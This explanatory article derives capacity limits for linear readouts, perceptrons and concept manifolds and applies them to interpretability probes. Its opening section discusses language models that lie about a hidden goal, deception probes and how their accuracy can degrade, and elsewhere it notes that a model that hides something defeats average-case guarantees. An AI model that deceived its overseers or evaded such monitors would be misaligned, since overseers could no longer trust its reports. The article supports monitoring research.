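# How many concepts a neural network can represent and a monitor can read: limits from statistical mechanics

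## The question and the terms it needs

The capacity of a neural network is the number of memorised patterns or concepts it can hold before it starts to fail. Physicists began calculating such limits in the 1980s using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a large system from the interactions of its small parts. The limits matter again because researchers want to read concepts, including some that bear on safety, from the internal activity of language models.

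For example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had identical structure and a reader could not tell the lie from the honest denial. They then gave the models' internal activity to a probe, a small classifier trained to flag statements a model believes to be false. Its AUROC was 99.5%, which means it scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time.

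Anyone who wants to rely on such a probe needs to know whether the model has a clean representation of deception, present when the model deceives and absent otherwise. They also need to know whether that could change suddenly, through further training or because the model comes to represent more things at once. There are reasons to worry about both. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that deception probes partly fire on text that is only about deception, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that deception takes too many forms for a single universal probe to be easy to build. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from one group with far lower figures from others, one of them after reinforcement learning (training by reward) that never targeted the probe. These figures show that a probe can become less accurate,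 but not how quickly.

Those are measurements on particular models. The calculations from physics instead address how much a network of a given size could hold and what happens when it holds too much.

### Concepts as directions

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers at each position in the text. These numbers are called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's width, N. A concept is a property of the input that the network may encode in the list, such as "this text is in French". Most researchers call this a "feature", a term that is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that established the framework for this subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

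Their picture of how a network encodes concepts is geometric. A layer's activation is a list of N numbers, which can be treated as a point in N-dimensional space. Each concept has a direction in that space, and the activation is the sum of one arrow for each concept present, with longer arrows for stronger concepts. Projecting the activation onto a concept's direction gives a reading of that concept. The readings don't interfere with each other if all the directions are at right angles, but N dimensions have room for only N such directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts the thousands of dimensions in a layer with the millions of concepts a network seems to represent. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

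Even three concepts interfere with one another when their directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this example. Suppose the concepts are "in French", "mentions a dog" and "the speaker is lying". If only lying is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½. Setting negative readings to zero, as a common network component called a ReLU does, gives the right answer for all three. If the lie is in French, lying and French both read ½, so an alarm set to go off at 0.7 does not go off. If all three concepts are equally present, they cancel and produce the same activation as a text with none of them, so no method of reading can tell the two texts apart.

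This false signal from overlapping directions is called interference, and it can also raise a reading. Levine places five directions in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. When two neighbours are active, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1. When only one direction is active, the reading for an inactive neighbour is 0.31 instead of 0.

Networks can tolerate this when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a small number k of the M concepts are present in any one input. Sparse concepts are rarely active at the same time, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, a nonlinear step such as the ReLU can filter out small errors. Whether a layer can represent all M concepts therefore depends on k as well as M.

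The simplest way to read a concept is with a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects P labelled examples, records the activations for each, and fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum passes a threshold when the concept is present. The probe that separated the two denials was more complex: a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that read many layers and positions together. Its success shows that the activations contain information distinguishing the denials, but not that lying has a single direction, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work suggesting that deception may have many. A good score from any probe also doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe reads because, as Levine cautions, the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept.

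A linear probe also needs someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions are the original network's own concepts, and not just convenient coordinates for describing its activations.

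### What statistical mechanics adds

A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, because in a large system the details average out. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) observe in *Statistical physics of inference* that the same methods work when the small parts are bits, neurons or data points. The most useful physical model has been the spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths and signs. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, traces the connection between this physics and neural networks through Giorgio Parisi's share of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics and the 2024 prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton.

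In a neural network the randomness usually comes from the data. Each draw of P random examples with random labels gives the network a different problem, but in a large system many quantities have almost the same value for nearly every draw. Physicists call these quantities self-averaging, and one calculation covers almost all cases. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) notes that such a calculation does not cover the worst case, but that the worst case becomes rarer as systems grow. That rarity offers little reassurance for monitoring, because a model that has learned to hide something is not a random draw.

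The theorist varies the load α, which is the number of items divided by the resource that holds them, for example P/N. For each value of α, the theorist holds α fixed, lets N grow without limit, and then asks how the behaviour depends on α. The behaviour often changes sharply at a critical load. Elizabeth Gardner found a critical load for a single linear readout, and Hopfield's memory network also has one.

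A sharp change of this kind is called a phase transition, and the quantity whose value shows which phase a system is in is called the order parameter. For a magnet, it is the net magnetisation. For a memory network, it can be the similarity between the network's state and the pattern it should recall. Some transitions are abrupt, as when water freezes. Others are continuous, as when a warming magnet gradually loses its magnetisation until none is left at the critical temperature. The difference would matter to anyone running a monitor, because they would have a chance to notice readings getting worse during a continuous decline, but might not before a jump.

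Strictly, phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinite size. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, uses a bucket of water left out on a winter day to show why the idea still applies to finite systems. The bucket holds a finite number of molecules, around 10²⁵, so the water's properties change smoothly in the mathematical sense, but the change at 0°C is so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump. A layer with a few thousand dimensions is a much smaller system, though *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* reports that small systems often come surprisingly close to the infinite limit.

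Machine-learning papers use the vocabulary more loosely. Elhage and colleagues explicitly use "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change and make no claim about infinite systems. Researchers also haven't agreed on what to measure in a trained network. Pei matches terms from spin-glass physics with terms from neural networks but gives no counterpart for the order parameter.

Data can be enough to determine an answer but not enough to find it efficiently. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe problems of inferring hidden values from indirect observations. No method can succeed with too few observations. An efficient method succeeds with plenty, but in some problems an intermediate number determines the answer in principle while leaving it far harder to extract. Similarly, a network's activations could contain information that a practical monitor fails to extract.

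Many of the classic results come from the replica method, which is used to calculate the average, over random data, of the logarithm of some total, such as the number of weight settings that fit every example. Averaging the total itself is easier but misleading, because a few rare draws of the data with very large totals dominate the average. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) points out that a power is sometimes easier to average than a logarithm, and the method relies on this. The physicist imagines n copies of the system with the same data, calculates the average of the total's nth power for whole numbers n, and extends the resulting formula down to n = 0, which yields the average logarithm. The order parameters usually measure how similar the copies are to one another. The physicist has to guess the pattern of these similarities, and the simplest guess is that every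 pair of copies is equally similar. The method is not rigorous in general, but proofs have since confirmed some of its predictions, most notably for a standard model of a spin glass (Scardecchia, *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, 2025).

### Four counts called capacity

Physicists and interpretability researchers both write about "capacity", and they count at least four different things.

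In Gardner's and Hopfield's problems, the number of *items stored in the weights* is P, the number of labels or patterns a network can fit or recall. It measures what the network can reproduce but doesn't measure what an observer could work out by inspecting it. Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that in Hopfield's network, recalling a stored pattern from a nearby starting point is a very different task from inferring the stored patterns from the connections.

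*Concepts given a direction.* For any fixed limit on the overlap between two directions, the number of directions that fit into N dimensions grows exponentially with N. The limit guarantees only that each pair is well separated. For example, three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other are as far apart as three can be, but they sum to zero.

The number of *concepts readable at once* depends mostly on k, the number of active concepts, but also on the reading method and the error allowed. According to Shi and colleagues, a single fixed linear map that recovers every combination of k active concepts needs a width that grows nearly as k². Under suitable conditions, a method that solves a new optimisation problem for each input can work with a width that grows only as k, ignoring logarithmic factors. A monitor that watches for many concepts together depends most directly on the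 number readable at once.

To *compute with* concepts, later layers have to combine them, for instance to register that a text is in French *and* mentions a dog. Shi and colleagues report that a layer of width N can represent up to exponentially many yes-or-no concepts when few are active. But if a network of that width, with fixed depth and numerical precision, must be able to compute any chosen list of such combinations, the list can contain at most on the order of N²/log N of them.

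These counts grow at different rates as the network gets wider. If the width doubles, the number of stored patterns doubles at a fixed load, while the number of available directions, which grows exponentially with width, is roughly squared. The number of concepts that can be active while one linear map still reads them all rises by only about 40%, and the number of computable combinations rises not quite fourfold. The claims that a network's capacity grows exponentially with its width and that it grows in proportion to its width may both be right, because they can refer to different counts.

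Shi and colleagues go further and distinguish seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity in superposition. The physicists' original count, the number of patterns stored in the weights, is an eighth.

| Quantity | Expression | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | M/N | The number of candidate directions per dimension, readable or not |
| Feature capacity | A share between 0 and 1 for each concept, adding up to at most N | How concepts divide the dimensions among themselves |
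| Welch bound | Largest overlap at least √((M − N)/(N(M − 1))) | The worst overlap between any two directions |
| Linear-access width | N of order k² log M | Reading every combination of k concepts with one linear map |
| Sparse-recovery width | N of order k log(M/k) | Reading by solving an optimisation problem for each input |
| Information-theoretic capacity | At most N log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits | Telling messages apart when activations run from −R to R in steps of δ |
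| Computational capacity | Of order N²/log N outputs | Computing new concepts from those already present |

Even the three directions in the plane score differently from row to row. Their overcompleteness ratio is 1.5, and each concept's feature capacity is ⅔. By the Welch bound, some pair must overlap by at least ½, which is the overlap at 120°, so no other arrangement of three does better. None of these numbers shows that a ReLU reads any single active concept perfectly while nothing can read all three together.

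The count can depend on the readout method, even when the network and its concepts are fixed. Shi and colleagues put two concepts into a single dimension, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. If both concepts are rare, a ReLU readout recovers each almost perfectly. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variation in either, however rare they are. By the survey's measure of usable overlapping concepts, the dimension therefore holds two concepts with the ReLU readout and, at any error tolerance below one half, none with a linear readout. Two published figures are comparable only if they count the same thing under the same assumptions about the inputs, the error and the readout method.

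The notation is also confusing because Shi and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues use m for the width, Levine uses it for the number of concepts, and Zdeborová and Krzakala use M for observations. From here on, N is the width of the layer, M the number of concepts, k the number active at once, and P the number of stored patterns or labelled examples.

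## The perceptron: how many labelled examples one linear readout can fit

A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. A linear probe is a perceptron whose inputs are a layer's activations. To define the capacity, theorists place P points at random in N dimensions and label each one yes or no by coin toss. The capacity is the largest P for which some weight vector usually gets every label right. Because random labels have no pattern to learn, the capacity measures how much one readout can fit by memorisation alone. It counts labelled examples and does not depend on M, the number of concepts in the layer.

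### Counting the separable labellings

P points have 2^P possible labellings. A weight vector gets a labelling right if the flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to the vector, separates the points labelled yes from those labelled no. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the number of labellings for which such a boundary exists when the points are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. The result is usually called Cover's theorem, after a 1965 journal article, although Cover traced the proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

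The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out clearly. Let C(P, N) be the number of separable labellings of P points in N dimensions. When a new point arrives, every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

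C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

A single point can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and repeating the step gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

When P is at most N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient and adds up to 2^(P−1), so all 2^P labellings are separable. When P = N + 1, exactly two labellings are not. The smallest familiar case is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, shows that no perceptron can compute it. The two inputs and an adjustable threshold give N = 3 weights, and the four input combinations give P = 4 points. The formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16, and the two that fail are "exclusive or" and its negation.

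The guarantee ends at P = N, but a typical labelling stays separable well beyond that. The fraction of labellings that are separable, C(P, N)/2^P, equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads. At P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than N times. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be the one that does, so exactly half of the labellings are separable.

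Cover also described the threshold as a waiting time. If randomly labelled points arrive one by one, the number that a perceptron can separate has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get N heads. The average is 2N and the standard deviation is √(2N), so the threshold becomes sharper, relative to N, as the layer gets wider. The language model LLaMA 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096. At that width, a perceptron can separate about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points and about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

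Only the labels have to be random in this argument. The points can be any points in general position, so the threshold of 2N also holds for real activations, however strongly correlated they are. If the activations lie in a smaller subspace, its dimension replaces N. Cover extended the count to curved boundaries whose formula is linear in its weights. A probe that uses 4,096 activations together with their squares and pairwise products has about 8.4 million weights, so it can typically fit random labels on nearly 17 million examples.

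### Gardner's volume of solutions

Cover's count shows whether a solution exists. In papers from 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner asked how large the set of solutions is. Her method also applies to readouts that must classify examples correctly with a margin.

Only the direction of the weight vector w matters, so Gardner fixed its length at √N, which confines it to the surface of a sphere. Let x be an example and y its label, +1 or −1. The readout w·x/√N then has a standard deviation of 1 for a random example, and w is a solution if y(w·x)/√N is at least the margin κ for every example. The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere's surface occupied by solutions.

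Gardner used the replica method to average the logarithm of V, because the average of V does not show where the threshold is. At zero margin, any given weight vector gets each random label right with probability one half, so the average of V is 2^(−P), which is positive for every P. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) gives the full derivation.

The copies in this case are n weight vectors that face the same examples, and the average of Vⁿ is the chance that n vectors drawn at random from the sphere are all solutions. This chance depends only on the overlaps between the vectors, where the overlap of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by N. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If every pair has the same overlap, q, the readouts of one example by the n vectors have a common part, of variance q, and a separate part for each vector, of variance 1 − q. Extending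 the formula to n = 0 then gives

(1/N)⟨log V⟩ = the minimum over q of ½[log(1 − q) + q/(1 − q)] + α⟨log H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q))⟩.

Here α is the load P/N, H(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u, and the last average is over a standard Gaussian variable t, which represents the common part. The first term is entropic. It increases with q and so favours a small overlap, because the sphere has more room for vectors that differ. The second term decreases with q, because vectors that must fit the same examples tend to agree. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes q as the outcome of this competition and says that 1 − q reflects the typical size of the solution set. As the load grows, the second term matters more and q rises.

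At capacity q reaches 1, which means that any two solutions are practically the same vector. To find the load at which this happens, let q approach 1 in the formula. The first term grows like 1/(2(1 − q)). In the second, log H is close to zero when t is below −κ, and close to −(t + κ)²/(2(1 − q)) when t is above it. The sum is therefore approximately

[1 − α × ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t + κ)² Dt] / (2(1 − q)),

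where Dt means that t is weighted by a standard Gaussian. If the bracket is positive, the expression shoots up near q = 1, the minimum lies at some smaller q, and there is a whole region of solutions. If the bracket is negative, the expression falls without limit and the volume is zero. The capacity is the load at which the bracket vanishes:

1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t + κ)² Dt.

At zero margin the integral covers half of a Gaussian's variance, so it equals ½ and the capacity is 2. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) points out that this matches Cover's geometric answer, which came from a completely different argument. Demanding a margin is expensive:

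| Margin κ | Capacity α_c | Random labels that fit at N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | about 3,940 |
| 1 | 0.52 | about 2,130 |
| 2 | 0.20 | about 820 |

Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, derive the same formula in a few lines by considering the weight vector with the largest margin. That vector is a weighted sum of the examples, and only examples that lie on the margin contribute. At zero margin, the capacity is 2N examples for N weights. Half of the examples lie on the margin at capacity, so N examples fix the N weights.

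Physicists derived the formula, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that mathematicians have since proved it for every margin of zero or more. Their proofs rely on the problem being convex, meaning that any mixture of two solutions, once rescaled, is also a solution. Convexity also lets standard algorithms find a solution whenever one exists.

### Rare labels and one-bit weights

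So far yes and no have been equally likely, but most of the concepts that interest a monitor are rare. Gardner (1987) found that capacity increases when the patterns are biased towards one value. For a probe the reason is easiest to see with an adjustable threshold b. If only a fraction f of the labels are yes, the readout can set a high threshold, and most of the no examples then fall on the correct side without any effort. The threshold raises the margin for the yes examples to κ + b and lowers it for the no examples to κ − b. Writing I(κ) for the integral in the margin formula,

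1/α_c = the minimum over b of f·I(κ + b) + (1 − f)·I(κ − b).

At zero margin this gives a capacity of 2 examples per dimension when half of the labels are yes, 3.9 when a tenth are, and about 19 when one in a hundred is. When the fraction f of yes labels is very small, *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) gives a best threshold of about √(2|log f|) and a capacity of about 1/(2f|log f|). The capacity approximation converges slowly, and at f = 0.01 it still gives 11 instead of 19.

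At N = 4,096, a probe could memorise about 79,000 random labels if only 1% of them were yes. But a label that is nearly always no carries little information, and the perceptron stores about 1.6 bits per weight, slightly less than the 2 it stores for balanced labels.

Restricting the weights lowers the capacity. In *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, Krauth and Mézard (1989) studied the extreme case in which every weight is +1 or −1. N such weights hold N bits, so they can't store more than N random labels. An earlier replica calculation had given a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27 labels per weight. This exceeds the limit, so the calculation's assumption of equal overlaps had failed. Krauth and Mézard allowed the overlaps to take two values and got 0.83 labels per weight.

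They also gave a rough argument that makes the number plausible. There are 2^N binary weight vectors, all lying on Gardner's sphere. When the volume of continuous solutions has shrunk to a fraction 2^(−N) of the sphere, it should contain about one binary vector. This happens at a load of 0.85, where the overlap between two continuous solutions is only about 0.5.

As examples are added, the solutions with continuous weights draw together until only one direction is left. When the last solutions with binary weights disappear, however, typical ones still have an overlap of about 0.56, so they differ in more than a fifth of their weights. Krauth and Mézard identified this as a first-order, or abrupt, transition.

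Proving the value took 37 years. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) lists the early upper bounds, which fell from 0.9963 to 0.847. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that the capacity is at least 0.833, and Huang proved the matching upper bound, but each proof depended on an unverified numerical condition. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with computer-checked arithmetic, which completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work in Shmalo's paper.

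Binary weights that fit the examples can be hard to find even when they exist. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) explains that at every load, almost every solution is isolated, with no other solution nearby. The paper studies online algorithms, which set the weights one at a time and never revise them. The best of these provably finds solutions at loads up to 0.327, far below the capacity of 0.833. Li and Schoenbach prove that the chance of any online algorithm ending at an isolated solution shrinks to zero as N grows, so those that succeed must be finding the rare solutions that are not isolated. This illustrates the gap between what the data determine and what an efficient method can extract. An ordinary linear probe avoids this difficulty because its weights are continuous.

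### What a fitted probe is evidence of

Suppose a researcher collects 500 texts, some of them French, records their activations in a layer of width 4,096, and trains a probe that labels all 500 correctly. If the activations are in general position, such a probe must exist because there are fewer texts than dimensions. A perfect probe also exists for each of the other 2^500 − 1 ways to label the texts, but this doesn't mean the layer represents 2^500 concepts. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents French. Random labels can typically be fitted perfectly for up to about 8,192 texts.

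Reading only a fraction ρ of the coordinates lowers a probe's threshold to 2ρN, provided the coordinates are picked in advance. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) considers a perceptron that may use the best combination of ρN coordinates for the given labels. Choosing the coordinates this way gives the perceptron another way to fit the labels, so anyone who selects "the French neurons" after seeing the labels should not treat 2ρN as the limit.

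The usual remedy is to test the probe on held-out examples, which it did not train on. A probe that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new examples. If yes and no are equally common, the chance of guessing at least 70 out of 100 correctly is about 1 in 25,000, so even a modest score on a small test set is strong evidence against pure memorisation.

A probe trained on 500 examples will not necessarily do well on new ones. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries can both separate the training examples but classify the new point differently. With 500 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. At four randomly labelled examples per dimension, well past capacity, the training labels are rarely separable. When they are, Cover's formula implies that about a third of new points are still ambiguous.

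Cover deliberately left out two things that make real probes work better than his result suggests. Points of the same category tend to bunch together, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. When a probe succeeds on held-out data, it does so because the data have some structure of this kind, which is what the researcher wanted to know. Physicists have since extended Gardner's calculation from single points to whole categories.

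The margin is a second source of evidence. As Clark and Sompolinsky note, a larger margin makes a classifier robust to perturbations of the data, which helps it generalise. But in a wide layer, even random labels can be separated with a large margin. For 500 random points in 4,096 dimensions, Gardner's formula gives a best margin of about 2.7 standard deviations of the readout. A concept's margin would have to exceed this to be evidence on its own. Unlike Cover's threshold, this baseline assumes independent coordinates, so for real activations it is safer to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and compare the margins.

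Held-out data can still mislead when the same items appear in training and testing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in a test sentence also occur in the training text. A probe could therefore recognise the word and give a memorised answer, even if the network didn't represent grammar in any useful way.

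To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks in which each distinct word was randomly given one of 45 tags and kept it wherever it appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

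Hewitt and Liang limited the probe's capacity by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Selectivity on parts of speech rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and accuracy on the real task fell by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only reflect how easily a probe can identify the word from that layer.

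Control tasks assume that the network contributes nothing to the random task, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where that assumption looks wrong. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model, scored 74.48% on random tags of the same kind, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A random tag still depends on the identity of its word, which networks certainly encode. A high control score therefore shows that the real score could have come from memorisation, but not that it did.

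Later researchers have adapted the controls to whatever a probe might exploit in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which removes any advantage from knowing the position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

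Deception probes need the same care. If a probe's training and test examples come from the same few scenarios, a researcher can give each scenario a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and measure how much of the original score the second probe reproduces by recognising scenarios.

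## Concept manifolds: how many categories a layer can keep linearly separable

Gardner's calculation treats every example as a separate point with its own random label, but examples of the same concept share a label. A probe for French, for instance, has to give the same answer for every French text, even though different texts produce different activations. The activations of all inputs that share a concept form a cloud in the layer's N-dimensional space. Researchers call this cloud a concept manifold, whether or not it is smooth.

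Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky replaced Gardner's points with line segments and balls in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015), then extended the theory to manifolds of any shape in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. Each manifold gets a random yes-or-no label, and the readout must put every point of the manifold on the correct side. Manifold capacity is the largest load P/N at which some readout can usually do this. P now counts whole categories, so capacity is measured in categories per dimension.

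### How size and dimension lower the capacity

If every manifold shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2, as before. At the other extreme, each manifold extends without limit along D directions. A readout can then give the same answer across a whole manifold only if its weight vector is at right angles to all D directions. P manifolds take up PD dimensions in this way, and the readout must separate their centres in the N − PD dimensions that remain. It can separate two points per dimension, so P = 2(N − PD), which gives

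P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

The capacity for manifolds of finite size lies between these two values. A layer can therefore separate a number of categories proportional to its width, even if each category contains infinitely many points.

The simplest case in between is a category that varies in only one way, as when images of an object differ only in contrast. Each manifold is then roughly a line segment. Let R be half the segment's length, in units of the distance from the origin to its centre. A flat boundary that has both ends of a segment on one side has the whole segment there, so only the ends matter. At zero margin, Chung and colleagues found

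1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R.

At R = 0 the capacity is 2. At R = 1 it is 1, because the two ends of a random segment are then uncorrelated, and P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points. For unbounded lines it is ⅔, which matches the formula for D = 1. Simulations with only 200 dimensions matched the theory well.

Most categories vary in many ways at once. For balls of radius 1 in D dimensions, the capacity is 2/(D + 1). Even small balls are hard to separate if they have many dimensions. The weight vector has some component along each of the D axes of a ball of radius R, and together these components put the ball's nearest point about R√D standard deviations of the readout closer to the boundary than its centre. Separating the balls is then like separating points with an extra margin of R√D. For a radius of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the extra margin is 1, which cuts the capacity from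 2 to about 0.52.

| Shape of each category | Capacity | Categories at N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 8,192 |
| Segment, R = 1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Unbounded line | 0.67 | about 2,730 |
| Ball in 100 dimensions, R = 0.1 | about 0.52 | about 2,130 |
| Ball in 10 dimensions, R = 1 | 0.18 | about 745 |
| Ball in 100 dimensions, R = 1 | 0.02 | about 81 |

The general theory handles other shapes by working out how many dimensions each category uses up, which is 1/α. The calculation starts with a weight vector determined by all the manifolds except one. Because the manifolds are randomly oriented, the weight vector's components along the remaining manifold's directions form a random Gaussian vector, T. The nearest vector to T that puts the whole manifold on the correct side is V, which equals T if T already does so. The average squared distance from T to V is 1/α. For a single point at zero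 margin, T is one number and has the wrong sign half the time. The average is then ½, so each point uses up half a dimension.

The correction from T to V depends on a single point, called the anchor point, in the manifold or the solid shape that encloses it. Its location changes with the positions of the other manifolds. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* defines a manifold's radius by how far its anchor points spread from the centre, and its dimension by how many directions they spread in. A ball with the same radius and dimension has about the same capacity.

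Manifold size also limits how much rare labels raise the capacity. If a fraction f of the manifolds are labeled yes, a small f raises the capacity only when fR² is much smaller than 1. When fR² is much larger than 1, the capacity stays near 1/D even if f is tiny.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reviews measurements on networks trained to classify images. Capacity rises from the first layer to the last, while the manifolds' radius and dimension fall, most steeply in the last few layers. The basic theory assumes that the manifolds' positions are unrelated. Manifolds from real images violate this, especially in early layers, so the researchers first project out the directions that the manifolds' centres share.

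### Measuring separability without training a probe

A theorist can find the capacity by adding random categories until no readout separates them. In a trained network the categories are fixed, so researchers instead project the activations onto random subspaces with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates the labels. The critical dimension, N*, is the smallest number of dimensions in which this succeeds at least half the time, and the capacity for P categories is P/N*. A concept that remains separable in five random dimensions is much more prominent in the activations than one that needs 500.

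There is a formula for N*, so nobody has to run the projections. Because the problem is convex, like Gardner's, the weight vectors that classify every example correctly form a cone. Two flat subspaces in general position share a direction when their dimensions add up to more than N. A similar rule holds for cones if "dimension" means the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector's projection onto the cone. For examples x_i with labels y_i of +1 or −1, the rule leads to

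N* = ⟨‖Π(t)‖²⟩,

where t is a random Gaussian vector, and Π(t) is the nearest vector to t among all sums of the vectors y_i x_i with non-negative weights. Finding Π(t) is a routine optimisation problem. The method still needs labelled examples, but it has no classifier to train and no settings to tune.

Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, adapted the method to quantities such as an object's position. They proved that the change from unreadable to readable becomes sharp as N grows. Their guarantee is loose at practical sizes. For 95% confidence at N = 4,096, it allows an error of about 380 dimensions in either direction. In their simulations, though, the formula was a good approximation at N = 25 and almost exact at N = 200.

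### Learning a new concept from a few examples

A high capacity means that a good readout exists, but anyone building a probe has to find it, often from few examples. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) analysed a very simple method that averages the activations of m examples of each of two concepts to get two prototypes, then assigns each new input to the nearer prototype. This gives a linear probe whose weight vector is the difference between the prototypes.

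They tested it on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 categories that were not in its training data. Accuracy averaged over all pairs of new categories was 98.6% with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one. The same method reached only about 50% to 65% on raw pixels or on an untrained network, so most of the success came from what the network had learned from the training categories.

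Their theory predicts the error from the shapes of the two manifolds. The error rate on new examples of concept a, when the alternative is b, is H(SNR), where H is the Gaussian tail probability from Gardner's formula. The main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D_a m) + O_b/m + O_a).

- The signal S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a², the mean squared distance of a's points from their centre.
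- The bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1, is negative when a is the larger manifold.
- The dimension D_a is the effective number of directions in which a varies. If the variances along its axes are v_i, then D_a = (Σv_i)²/Σv_i².
- The overlaps O_a and O_b measure how much each manifold varies along the line that joins the centres.

For example, two manifolds of equal size whose centres are one radius apart have S = 1. If each varies equally in 35 directions, about the dimension Sorscher and colleagues found in the trained network, and one of those directions is the line between the centres, both overlaps are 1/35. The formula then gives an error of about 4% with one example of each concept and 0.6% with five. With unlimited examples, the error is still about 0.15% because of O_a. The prototypes locate the manifolds' centres but don't capture their shapes, which a better linear probe could use.

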